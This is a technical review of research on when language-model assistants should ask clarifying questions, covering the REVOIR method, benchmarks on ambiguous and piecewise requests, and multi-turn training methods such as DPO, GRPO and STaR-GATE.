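Each ambiguous question in the CondAmbigQA dataset comes with a list of possible intents that the assistant doesn't see. A simulated user has one of these intents, and a language model rates the final answer from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two variants that use the same list of weighted interpretations. One scores questions by information gain, and the other keeps asking until the weights are concentrated enough. Both came close to REVOIR in correctness when the first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

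The belief is the same in all three programs and only the rule for using it differs, so the saving must come from valuing the answer that follows a question.

REVOIR compares less favourably with simpler methods. ReAct, a common way of prompting, has the model write a thought and then an action, in this case a question or an answer, without keeping an explicit belief. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and no corrections, ReAct scored 0.541 for correctness and used about 2,600 tokens per conversation. REVOIR scored between 0.537 and 0.553, depending on how many words users were willing to read and write, and used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens. At the tightest word limits, REVOIR matched ReAct's correctness with half as many questions (1.9 against 3.8) but used about four times as many tokens.

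Sampling ReAct 20 times at each turn and choosing the best candidate with a vote and a judge scored 0.564, higher than any setting of REVOIR in this test. It asked 5.6 questions per conversation and used 73,900 tokens. An operator who cares only about correctness might prefer it, but REVOIR gave a better combination of correctness and effort for a user who minds questions even slightly.

How much effort REVOIR saved by relying on corrections depended on the word limits. At the most generous limits, Llama-3.1-8B went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. At the tightest limits, the total number of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, because the program was already asking few questions. ReAct's total rose from 3.8 to 5.1. Its prompt told the model that it could answer sooner and wait for feedback, but this was not enough to make it ask less.

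Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that more reasoning did not help a model choose better between asking and acting. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it responds. Above the "low" level it asked very few questions, and correctness did not improve steadily. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it has understood the request.

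When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned more than minimally, it scored higher by answering immediately than with any of the interactive methods. Its answers were long and covered several readings at once. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring didn't penalise length, so we can't tell whether users would like such answers, but many people would probably rather skim four names than answer a question. This approach doesn't work for some requests. If a user with two bookings says "cancel my booking", an assistant can't cover both readings without cancelling both bookings.

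### Preferences in the kitchen

The second experiment uses ADAPT, a text simulation in which a household assistant prepares breakfast for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences the finished breakfast satisfies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on Llama-3.1-70B, which the other methods in the table also used. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way.

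The "familiar people" in the table are those whose profiles were available for training or as examples.

| Method | Familiar people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
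| Assistant that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

At its best, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, well above the fine-tuned policy, while asking about a fifth as many questions. These results depend on example profiles in the prompt, which list the full preferences of the familiar people. When REVOIR cooked for one of those people, the examples included that person's own profile, so the 56.0% for new people better indicates how it would perform for a stranger. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of preferences, still more than the fine-tuned policy and about as many as an assistant that asked eleven times as many questions.

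Much of this depended on how the program represented its belief. One version kept six hypotheses, each a complete set of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36%, no better than ReAct. Ten yes/no preferences can combine in 1,024 ways, so six complete sets cover very few of the possibilities. The version in the table instead gives each preference its own probability. Spoken dialogue systems similarly kept a separate belief for each slot. Neither method can represent connections, such as that someone who avoids dairy in coffee probably avoids it in pancakes too.

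Adding example profiles raised the result for the version with six complete sets to between 48% and 50%. The examples presumably showed the model which preferences tend to go together, so it could write more realistic sets.

### Are the weights probabilities?

REVOIR multiplies rewards by its weights as if they were probabilities. For this to be valid, the weights must add up to one and also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the intents given a weight of 0.8 turn out to be right.

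One reason to doubt the weights in the question-answering version is that the model is prompted to rate only whether the user's words fit an interpretation, not how common that interpretation is. A rare reading and a common one that fit equally well should therefore get the same weight. In the booking example, "cancel my booking" fits A and B equally well, so a consistency rating would leave out the other evidence that gave A its 0.8.

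The prompt also defines a rating of 0 to mean that at least one of the user's replies contradicts the interpretation. If the customer answers "B" and the model follows this instruction, booking A gets a weight of 0 and the assistant cancels B, even though Bayes' rule left the two bookings equally likely after that answer. Arnould and colleagues measured how much deleting contradicted hypotheses can hurt performance in Twenty Questions. REVOIR can restore a deleted interpretation on a later turn, but only if it hasn't already acted.

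The size of a rating has no fixed meaning either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for the logarithm of a likelihood. If it were a natural logarithm, ratings of 10 and 5 would mean odds of about 148 to 1. But the program divides the ratings by their total, so the same pair gives odds of 2 to 1.

A language model also assigns probabilities to text directly, and these could in principle replace the ratings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided them because they are often affected by typos and text length, which are unrelated to meaning. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them with a correction for length. It averages the log probability that the model gives each token in the text of the user's true goal, and scores a question by how much this average rises after the user answers.

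The correction makes long and short goals comparable, but the result is no longer the probability of the goal. If the average rises from −1.0 to −0.8, the gain is 0.2 whatever the goal's length, but a goal of 20 tokens becomes about 55 times as probable and one of 40 tokens about 3,000 times.

The measure also requires the text of the true goal, which the assistant doesn't have during a real conversation. Deng and colleagues therefore compute it only in training, where a simulated user's goal is known, and use it as a reward. At run time, the trained model writes a question or stays silent after each tool call. On simulated customer-service tasks, with five models as the main agent, this approach raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps per conversation.

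People often find it easier to say which of two things is more likely than to put a number on either, and the same seems to hold for language models. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use such comparisons in one version of a program called GOOD. The program's belief is a list of sets of goals, written in plain words, which changes over time. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". In this version, a language model compares two sets at a time, and the program records wins and losses. The program treats a set as likely if its share of wins is high enough and its record is long and consistent enough to trust.

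GOOD shows the model the likely and unlikely goals and lets it decide whether to act or keep talking, instead of maximising an explicit quantity. This takes extra model calls, since comparing every pair in a list of 20 goals requires 190 comparisons. In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one configuration of GOOD did as well as or better than an agent that simply reread the whole conversation, at a slightly higher cost per round. The evidence is modest because this result uses the best of several configurations for each task and a language model did the scoring.

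Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking separately, on 30 multiple-choice questions. They rephrased each of the five options four times and had the model find a correct one among the 20. Pairwise comparison found one every time. When asked directly for a probability distribution, the model put a correct option first only 56% to 61% of the time. It evidently had the information needed to rank the options but couldn't express it as numbers when asked.

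Even a perfect ranking doesn't give the probability of each intent. If 20 mutually exclusive intents are ranked without ties, the second-ranked intent wins 18 of its 19 comparisons, a share of 0.95, although at most one of the 20 can be right. And if booking A is more likely than booking B, A wins the comparison whether its probability is 0.55 or 0.99, but an assistant needs to know which it is to decide whether to ask.

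In another test, the model had to write ten candidate answers itself, which might not include the right one. Every method dropped to between 27% and 37%, and pairwise comparison, at 33%, did no better than answering directly. So ranking was not the main difficulty. Weighting the hypotheses carefully can't help if the correct one is missing, and weights that add up to one assign no probability to that case. If the true intent is missing from the list 30% of the time, a weight of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of at most 0.56.

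The REVOIR experiments also suggest, indirectly, that the same weight means different things in different models. One variant asks questions until its weights are concentrated enough, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned this stopping point separately for each model, on a scale from 0 (all weights equal) to 1 (all the weight on one interpretation). Without corrections, the best value was 0.85 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Llama-3.1-70B. The models also differ in how well they answer, which affects when they should stop, but the gaps seem too large for that alone to explain. When users could make corrections, the best value fell for GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, as it should in theory, because a program that can be corrected has less reason to ask. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose to 0.85.

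This evidence suggests that the weights are rough scores, not probabilities. REVOIR can still make good decisions with them because many decisions don't need precise numbers. In the booking example, with perfect answers, asking is best at any belief from 0.5 up to 0.95. A program that mistakes 0.6 for 0.8 will still correctly ask, but one that mistakes 0.9 for 0.97 will cancel a flight when it should have asked. The threshold gets closer to certainty as mistakes become more damaging, so the weights are least adequate for actions the user can't undo.

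### Looking further ahead

Even with perfect weights, REVOIR would sometimes act too early because it looks only one step ahead, as in the booking example with unreliable answers.

Something similar may have happened in the kitchen. Each question there carried a penalty of only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. Yet REVOIR stopped after about two questions and scored far below an assistant that knew the preferences. A single answer may not change the breakfast plan enough for REVOIR to detect a benefit, even if three answers together would. But the assistant that always asked did no better with 22 questions, so perhaps the remaining questions would have given REVOIR little useful information.

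The rule in Battleship has a similar gap because it counts only how much an answer improves the next shot. This did less harm because the Captain had a fixed supply of 15 questions, and asking them used up no shots. With the rule, Llama-4-Scout asked almost all 15 and spread them over the game, whereas on its own it asked most of its questions at the start. The program also chose its questions by information gain, which counts partial progress, and used the chance of a hit only to decide when to ask. REVOIR could combine the two measures in the same way.

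The same method needs far more computation to look further ahead. REVOIR simulates 25 replies for one step. Two steps would take another 25 for each of these, or 625, and three steps would take 15,625. Extending only the branches where the answer doesn't settle what to do would take less computation. For the two bookings, considering a second question only after a contrary answer is enough to make asking look better than cancelling immediately.

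## Do current language models ask when they should?

REVOIR decides whether to ask a question by comparing the value of asking with the value of acting. Most chat assistants have no separate program that makes this comparison. Given "cancel my booking", the model writes a reply that its training has made likely. To handle an underspecified request well, it has to identify what is missing, ask about it if the answer would be useful enough to justify the question, and then use the answer. A model can fail at any of these steps, and most tests measure only one.

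### Noticing ambiguity and asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared whether models recognize ambiguous questions with whether they ask for clarification. The study used 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which its annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models answered the questions, and another model checked each reply for a clarifying question. In a separate test, the ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table gives the results for six of the models.

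| Model | Called ambiguous, of the ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous, of the unambiguous questions | Asked about, of the ambiguous questions | Asked about, with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
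| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Every model except GPT-4 recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none of the ten asked a clarifying question about more than 5% of them. When the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages, eight models asked less often and the other two asked at the same rate. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but a model can't tell from a passage about the 1982 film which film the user meant.

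Su and Cardie conclude that models know about the ambiguity but don't show it. The third column shows that "know" is too strong for some of them. Qwen2.5-14B called about two thirds of all questions ambiguous, regardless of whether they were, so its judgment would be a poor guide to when to ask. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did distinguish the two kinds of question, labeling ambiguous questions as ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than unambiguous ones. The few clarifying questions that models asked were no better targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it sought clarification on 5.4% of the unambiguous questions, slightly more than its rate for ambiguous ones.

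The test also gave the models little reason to ask. The prompt requested an answer, and no user was there to reply to a question, so asking had no value. The models tested are several generations old, and some newer ones ask much more often when they work as agents.

### How often people ask

People also encounter many ambiguities without asking about them. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations between pairs of people building with coloured blocks in the game Minecraft. In each pair, an architect who could see a target structure described it to a builder. The players asked 182 clarifying questions and another 218 to confirm that something was right.

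Hardly any of these clarifying questions were about ambiguous references such as "the previous one". Madge and colleagues examined 40 such references and found only one that came close to being the subject of a later question. Builders usually guessed, placed the blocks and then asked "like that?" They did ask beforehand about task details, such as the colour of the blocks or the direction of a row.

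This is roughly what decision theory recommends, since the architect can see a misplaced block at once and the builder can easily remove it. A missing colour leaves six options, so it is more worth asking about than a reference with two readings. Still, one builder guessed wrong about what "the previous one" meant and had to redo the work, while a language model given the same conversation asked which of two readings the architect meant.

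The models generally asked more about ambiguous references than people did, and less about the task. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world, while the human builders asked about none. But the prompt required the models to ask if an instruction was potentially unclear, so the result doesn't show what they do by default.

A low asking rate is not an error in itself, because some missing details don't matter. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes test conversations with a label at every turn for whether the user had said enough for the assistant to answer. Eight people checked 504 of these conversations and found that some of the supposedly missing details only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. An assistant that answered without them would have been right, but the test would have counted its answer as premature.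 The researchers corrected the labels and kept 423 conversations.

### When the user supplies every detail

A user may also provide the missing details without being asked. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models can use details given this way. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents.

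The first piece of one arithmetic problem is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other pieces add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and picking whichever best fits the conversation. The assistant can reply however it likes, but it isn't told that more details are coming. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

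Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction and summarise the result as a fall in average performance from 90% to 65% when the instruction is given in pieces. That is a relative drop of 28%, but their full table shows an average relative drop of 39% across models and tasks. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the models averaged about 84% with the complete instruction and 49% with the pieces.

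The wording of the pieces explains little of this. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance was already much less reliable when the user revealed the instruction in two pieces, and splitting it into more pieces made little further difference.

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to lower aptitude and higher unreliability. Aptitude is a model's score in its better runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between its better and worse runs (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). When models received the instruction in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points in this condition.

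This split can make a model's ability look more intact than it is. On a task with a right or wrong answer, every run scores 0 or 100. Suppose a model succeeds in all ten runs when given the complete instruction and in six of ten when given it in pieces. Its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, so the whole loss counts as unreliability. A drop in the chance of success from 100% to 60% produces this pattern whatever its cause.

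In the POMDP, an assistant shouldn't do worse when a request arrives in pieces than when it arrives in one message. Once it has every piece, it should have the same belief about what the user wants, since its own earlier guesses add no evidence. But Laban and colleagues found that models attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. The models also give too much weight to the first and last turns.

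The user eventually reveals every detail, so failing to ask can't be the main problem here. An assistant that only replied "Go on" would have all the information it needed by the end.

### The dispute about the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users say and what models infer. They consider an early attempt at an answer reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful and a guess at what a typical user wants is often useful. A real user would object to a wrong guess, but the simulated user never does. For example, if the assistant wrongly assumes that Jay needs 100 snowballs, the simulated user may just mention that some of them melt, which the assistant can easily take as approval.

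They split the probability of a reply R, given the conversation C, into two factors:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The first factor is how well the model carries out a known intent I, and the second is how well it infers the intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that models fail at the second, and that larger models or better training alone can't fix this because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

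Liu and colleagues propose a remedy in which a second model, the Mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The Mediator follows a short list of rules. Another model wrote these rules after comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions on which the assistant had succeeded. Liu and colleagues tested the Mediator on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

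| Model | Complete instruction | Pieces | Pieces, rewritten by the Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2 an average of 92.7% with complete instructions, but its scores on the four tasks average 91.1%.)

The Mediator recovered 20 to 24 points, about 60% of the loss for each model. This supports the claim that inferring the intent is the difficult part, since the same assistant does much better once another model has done it. But it counts against the claim that the information is missing, because the Mediator reads the same conversation as the assistant.

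The rules don't describe any particular user's habits either. Under one of them, the Mediator collects the facts the user provided and ignores the assistant's replies. This fits Laban and colleagues' explanation that a model's own early guesses mislead it. Another of their experiments also supports this explanation. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when the same list was the only message. The last message was complete in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier messages.

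Training can also recover much of the lost accuracy. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B learned to wait until it had every piece of a request and then answer as it would if given the complete request at once. Its accuracy on requests given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

The objection to the passive user is still fair, because a user who rejected wrong guesses would give the assistant extra evidence, and scores would probably rise. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, since their remedy changes what the assistant reads but leaves the user passive. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to be harder than their simulation, because real users misunderstand things, give up, or never mention a crucial detail. The objection and this expectation could each be right about different users.

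### When the intent changes

In these experiments the user's intent stays the same, and only the assistant's knowledge of it grows. The benchmark in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* adds users who revise a detail or switch to a different task. Each conversation ends at an existing test problem, so the original answer can still be used for scoring, and a language model invents the earlier turns. If the problem concerns a restaurant in Brooklyn, the user might first ask for one in New York and then correct this, or might begin with another task that leads up to the restaurant.

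The results for GPT 5.5 show how much each kind of change matters. Each kind occurs twice per conversation, so the last row of the table has six changes over seven turns.

| What the user does | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Reveals details later | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
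| Revises details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switches tasks | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Switching tasks did the most harm in arithmetic and database queries, while giving details late did the most harm in web search. Small differences mean little, especially in software repair, where each of the 50 problems is worth 2 points.

All nine models in the study lost between 16% and 23% of their arithmetic score when the user made all three kinds of change. In software repair, the results ranged from no loss for DeepSeek V3.2 to a score of zero for three models. GPT 5.1's zero is weak evidence of how well it understands intent, because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files.

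The size of the loss also depends heavily on the test. When the user revealed two details late, GPT-5.1's arithmetic score fell only from 98% to 97%. GPT-5.2, a newer model, fell from 94.5% to 69.6% when Liu and colleagues gave it problems from the same dataset in pieces. The difference probably reflects how much of the problem the first message contained, and perhaps how much the models reasoned before replying.

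The benchmark separates losing track of the user's intent from failing to act on it. At the end of each turn in the arithmetic conversations, GPT 5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two late details and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. In another test, every user message included a correct summary of the current intent. For database queries with two switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when a single message contained the complete request. So failure to track the intent caused most of the loss, but some remained even when the model was given the current intent.

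### Agents that can stop to ask

An agent working on a long task can ask its user a question at any point, but a late answer may be less useful than an early one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that together separate the decision to ask from the value of the answer.

Gulati and colleagues ran three models through 100 sessions each of simulated office tasks. Every task lacked some information, and the models had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but 52% could be too high or too low, because every task had gaps and only some of them were harmless.

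In the other experiment, the models couldn't ask for the missing information. The program inserted it as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks where the agent used various software tools.

| When the information arrives | Goal was missing | Input was missing |
|---|---|---|
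| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal, such as what the agent should produce, is worth nearly 40 points early on and almost nothing by the halfway mark. Information about an input, such as which data source to use, is worth less at the start but loses its value more slowly, because an agent can partly work it out by exploring. When the models could ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked its first on average 43% of the way through a session, and Claude 50%. If the same pattern holds for the office tasks, the models asked about goals too late for the answers to help much.

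Late answers can still help. In a set of software-repair tasks with a missing constraint, success was 0.68 when the constraint arrived after 90% of the work and 0.56 when it never arrived. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification past the halfway point is worse than none.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. It ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and carry out its tool calls. Each of 48 tasks had a complete version and six others in which the goal, context or constraints were unclear or missing.

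Gaps in the goal reduced the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. That drop includes agents that sensibly stopped to ask but got no reply. Gaps in the constraints reduced completion by only 2 points, but the share of runs that met the constraints fell by 73 points. The agents finished the work but broke rules that the user hadn't stated clearly or at all.

Huang and colleagues then estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. For each run in which the agent asked something, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. In this estimate, much of the unfinished work was completed, but most of the constraint violations remained. An agent may get stuck and ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but it has no reason to stop for a restriction it hasn't heard of. In REVOIR's terms, the true intent is missing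 from the list of hypotheses, so no question about it seems worth asking.

How often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models. An asking rate measured in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model asks in a company's own product, where the instructions and users are also different.

The estimate also assumes that an agent would use information from a late answer as well as if the original request had included it. Results from Gulati and colleagues and from Laban and colleagues suggest that it often wouldn't, so the agents' questions probably help less than estimated.

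## How are language models trained to do well over a whole conversation?

The agents in these tests often asked nothing, or asked too late for the answer to help much. One likely reason is that developers usually train chat assistants on people's preferences between single replies, while the benefit of a question comes only in a later reply.

### Why raters prefer answers

In the standard procedure, raters read the conversation so far and rank several candidates for the assistant's next message. Training then makes messages like the preferred ones more likely. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) argues that raters can't easily judge a question because they never see what the assistant would do with the answer. A complete reply that guesses the user's intent looks better to them than a question that leaves the task unfinished.

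Suppose 100 customers with bookings A and B write "cancel my booking", and 80 of them want A cancelled. Each compares two replies, "I've cancelled A" and "Which booking?" The 80 prefer the first because it gives them what they want at once. The other 20 prefer the question. A model that learns from this majority will cancel A, although under the payoffs used so far, asking is worth 9 points on average and cancelling only 6. The votes don't record how much each customer stands to lose. Asking leaves the 80 customers one point worse off each, but saves the other 20 customers 19 points each.

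Zhang, Knox and Choi offer this explanation as speculation, but it has some support in earlier work. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Omar Shaikh and colleagues that found a negative correlation between preference training and a model's attempts to ask follow-up questions.

### Rating a question by what follows it

Zhang and colleagues propose letting the conversation continue before anyone rates it. They used factual questions to which several annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one a simulated user wanted. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and the model then answers that user. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. The direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies by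 itself, and it wins ties, which discourages unnecessary questions. In the booking example, the clarifying question would satisfy all 100 customers and the cancellation would satisfy 80.

These scores determine which reply is better in each pair used for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the model's probability of giving the better reply relative to the worse one.

The table gives results on 1,960 test questions. The F1 score, here on a scale of 0 to 100, measures how well the model's answers match those the simulated users expected.

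| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained by imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, replies ranked by later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

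The third and fourth rows use the same candidate questions and differ only in how the questions are ranked. Ranking by later turns scored between 4.4 and 5.6 points higher than ranking with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. This shows that judging single replies picks out worse questions. It doesn't test whether judging single replies favours answers over questions, because both rows rank questions only against other questions.

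The models in the last row could choose whether to ask a clarifying question or answer directly. They asked 56% to 61% of the time, but were not very good at choosing when. With Llama 2, asking equally often but at random lowered the F1 score only from 24.3 to 23.4. The model's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at answering directly when it already had the right answer, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random choices.

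Always asking also helped with unambiguous questions, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking questions can help a model find the right answer even when there is no ambiguity. The gain may instead come from the simulated user's access to the expected answer. The program discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it, which a person who didn't know the answer couldn't do.

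### The objective and the training loop

This method looks one exchange ahead. In general, multi-turn training maximises the expected score of the whole conversation:

J(θ) = E[ R(τ, g) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, g the latent intent, τ the full transcript and R the outcome reward. The average is over the possible intents, the user's replies and the model's random choices. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that a high score for every reply doesn't guarantee a high R. For example, an assistant may draft a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't belong in the same article.

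The training program draws a task with a hidden intent and gives the intent to a user simulator. The model and the simulator talk until the conversation ends, and the program scores the result. It then changes the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring conversations more likely, and samples new conversations with the changed model.

The size and direction of the change come from the policy gradient:

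∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ, g) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ]

The term ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the direction of change in the weights that most increases the probability of action a_t after history h_t. The formula multiplies this term by the reward, so training raises the probability of actions more when they come from good conversations. The probability of a transcript is a product of the model's probabilities and the user's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the user's part drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on θ. Training therefore needs samples of what users say but not a formula for how likely they are to say it, which a belief update does need.

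An action can be a single token or a whole message. The log probability of a message is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient is the same either way if every token in the message gets the same reward. The choice matters when a method limits the size of an update. Many methods stop pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set margin. If each of 50 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole message becomes about 2.7 times as likely, even though no token has reached a 20% margin.

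Raw rewards make the gradient noisy. If every conversation scores between 80 and 90, each one pushes its own actions up, and only the small differences carry information. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several conversations from the same starting point and compares each with the others. Conversation i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. This advantage replaces the reward in the gradient. Conversations above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If all of them score the same, the group teaches the model nothing.

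Hidden intent creates a trap here. If the program replays one task to form a group, every simulated customer in the group wants the same thing. Suppose half the conversations ask first and half cancel A at once. When the customer wants A, the scores are 9 and 10, the mean is 9.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and asking gets an advantage of −1. When the customer wants B, the scores are 9 and −10, and asking gets +1. With 80% of customers wanting A, the average advantage of asking is

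0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6

and the model learns to cancel without asking. This is the raters' mistake again, because dividing by σ makes a loss of one point count as much as a loss of nineteen. Without the division, the average advantage is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 9.5 = 1.5, and the model correctly learns to ask. It also learns to ask if each group mixes customers who write the same words but want different bookings.

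### Imitating the best conversations

Self-training is simpler than the policy gradient. The program samples many conversations, keeps the best and trains the model to imitate them. In *STaR-GATE*, an early example, Andukuri and colleagues paired 550 everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, with 110 invented personas. They kept the training and test sets apart, which gave 25,500 combinations. GPT-4 read each persona and wrote an ideal answer for it. Mistral 7B, a small model that couldn't see the persona, had up to three turns to question another model that played it.

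The reward was the log probability that the original Mistral model assigned to the ideal answer given the conversation. A question therefore scored well if the reply made the ideal answer easier to predict. For each combination, the program sampled ten conversations and kept the one with the highest reward. It then fine-tuned the original model on the conversations it had kept. The next round sampled from the newly trained model.

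After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Three variations in the training data help explain this result. A model trained only on the selected questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. A model trained on GPT-4's ideal answers learned to invent facts about the user, because those answers used details that weren't in the conversation. The successful version was trained on both the selected questions and the model's own answers.

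In the third variation, the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations. GPT-4 preferred these answers in only 57% of comparisons after two rounds and 50% after three. So most of the improvement seems to have come from using the replies better, and little from asking better questions. In Battleship, too, better questions barely helped a model that couldn't use the answers.

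*STaR-GATE* set the length of each conversation at random and then repeated the request to prompt a final answer, so the model learned nothing about whether to ask a question.

### Scoring a reply by its simulated future

Wu and colleagues train the model on every reply in the conversation, whether it is a question, a draft or a suggestion. The reward for a reply m after history h is the average score of the conversations that could follow:

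MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(h, m, later turns; g) ]

This is close to the value of an action in the Bellman equation, but the program estimates it by continuing the conversation with a simulated user, usually for only a few turns to save computation. The score R is the sum of a measure of how well the final result meets the goal, a penalty for the amount of text, and a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. The program then uses these rewards to rank replies for DPO or to train the model directly by reinforcement learning.

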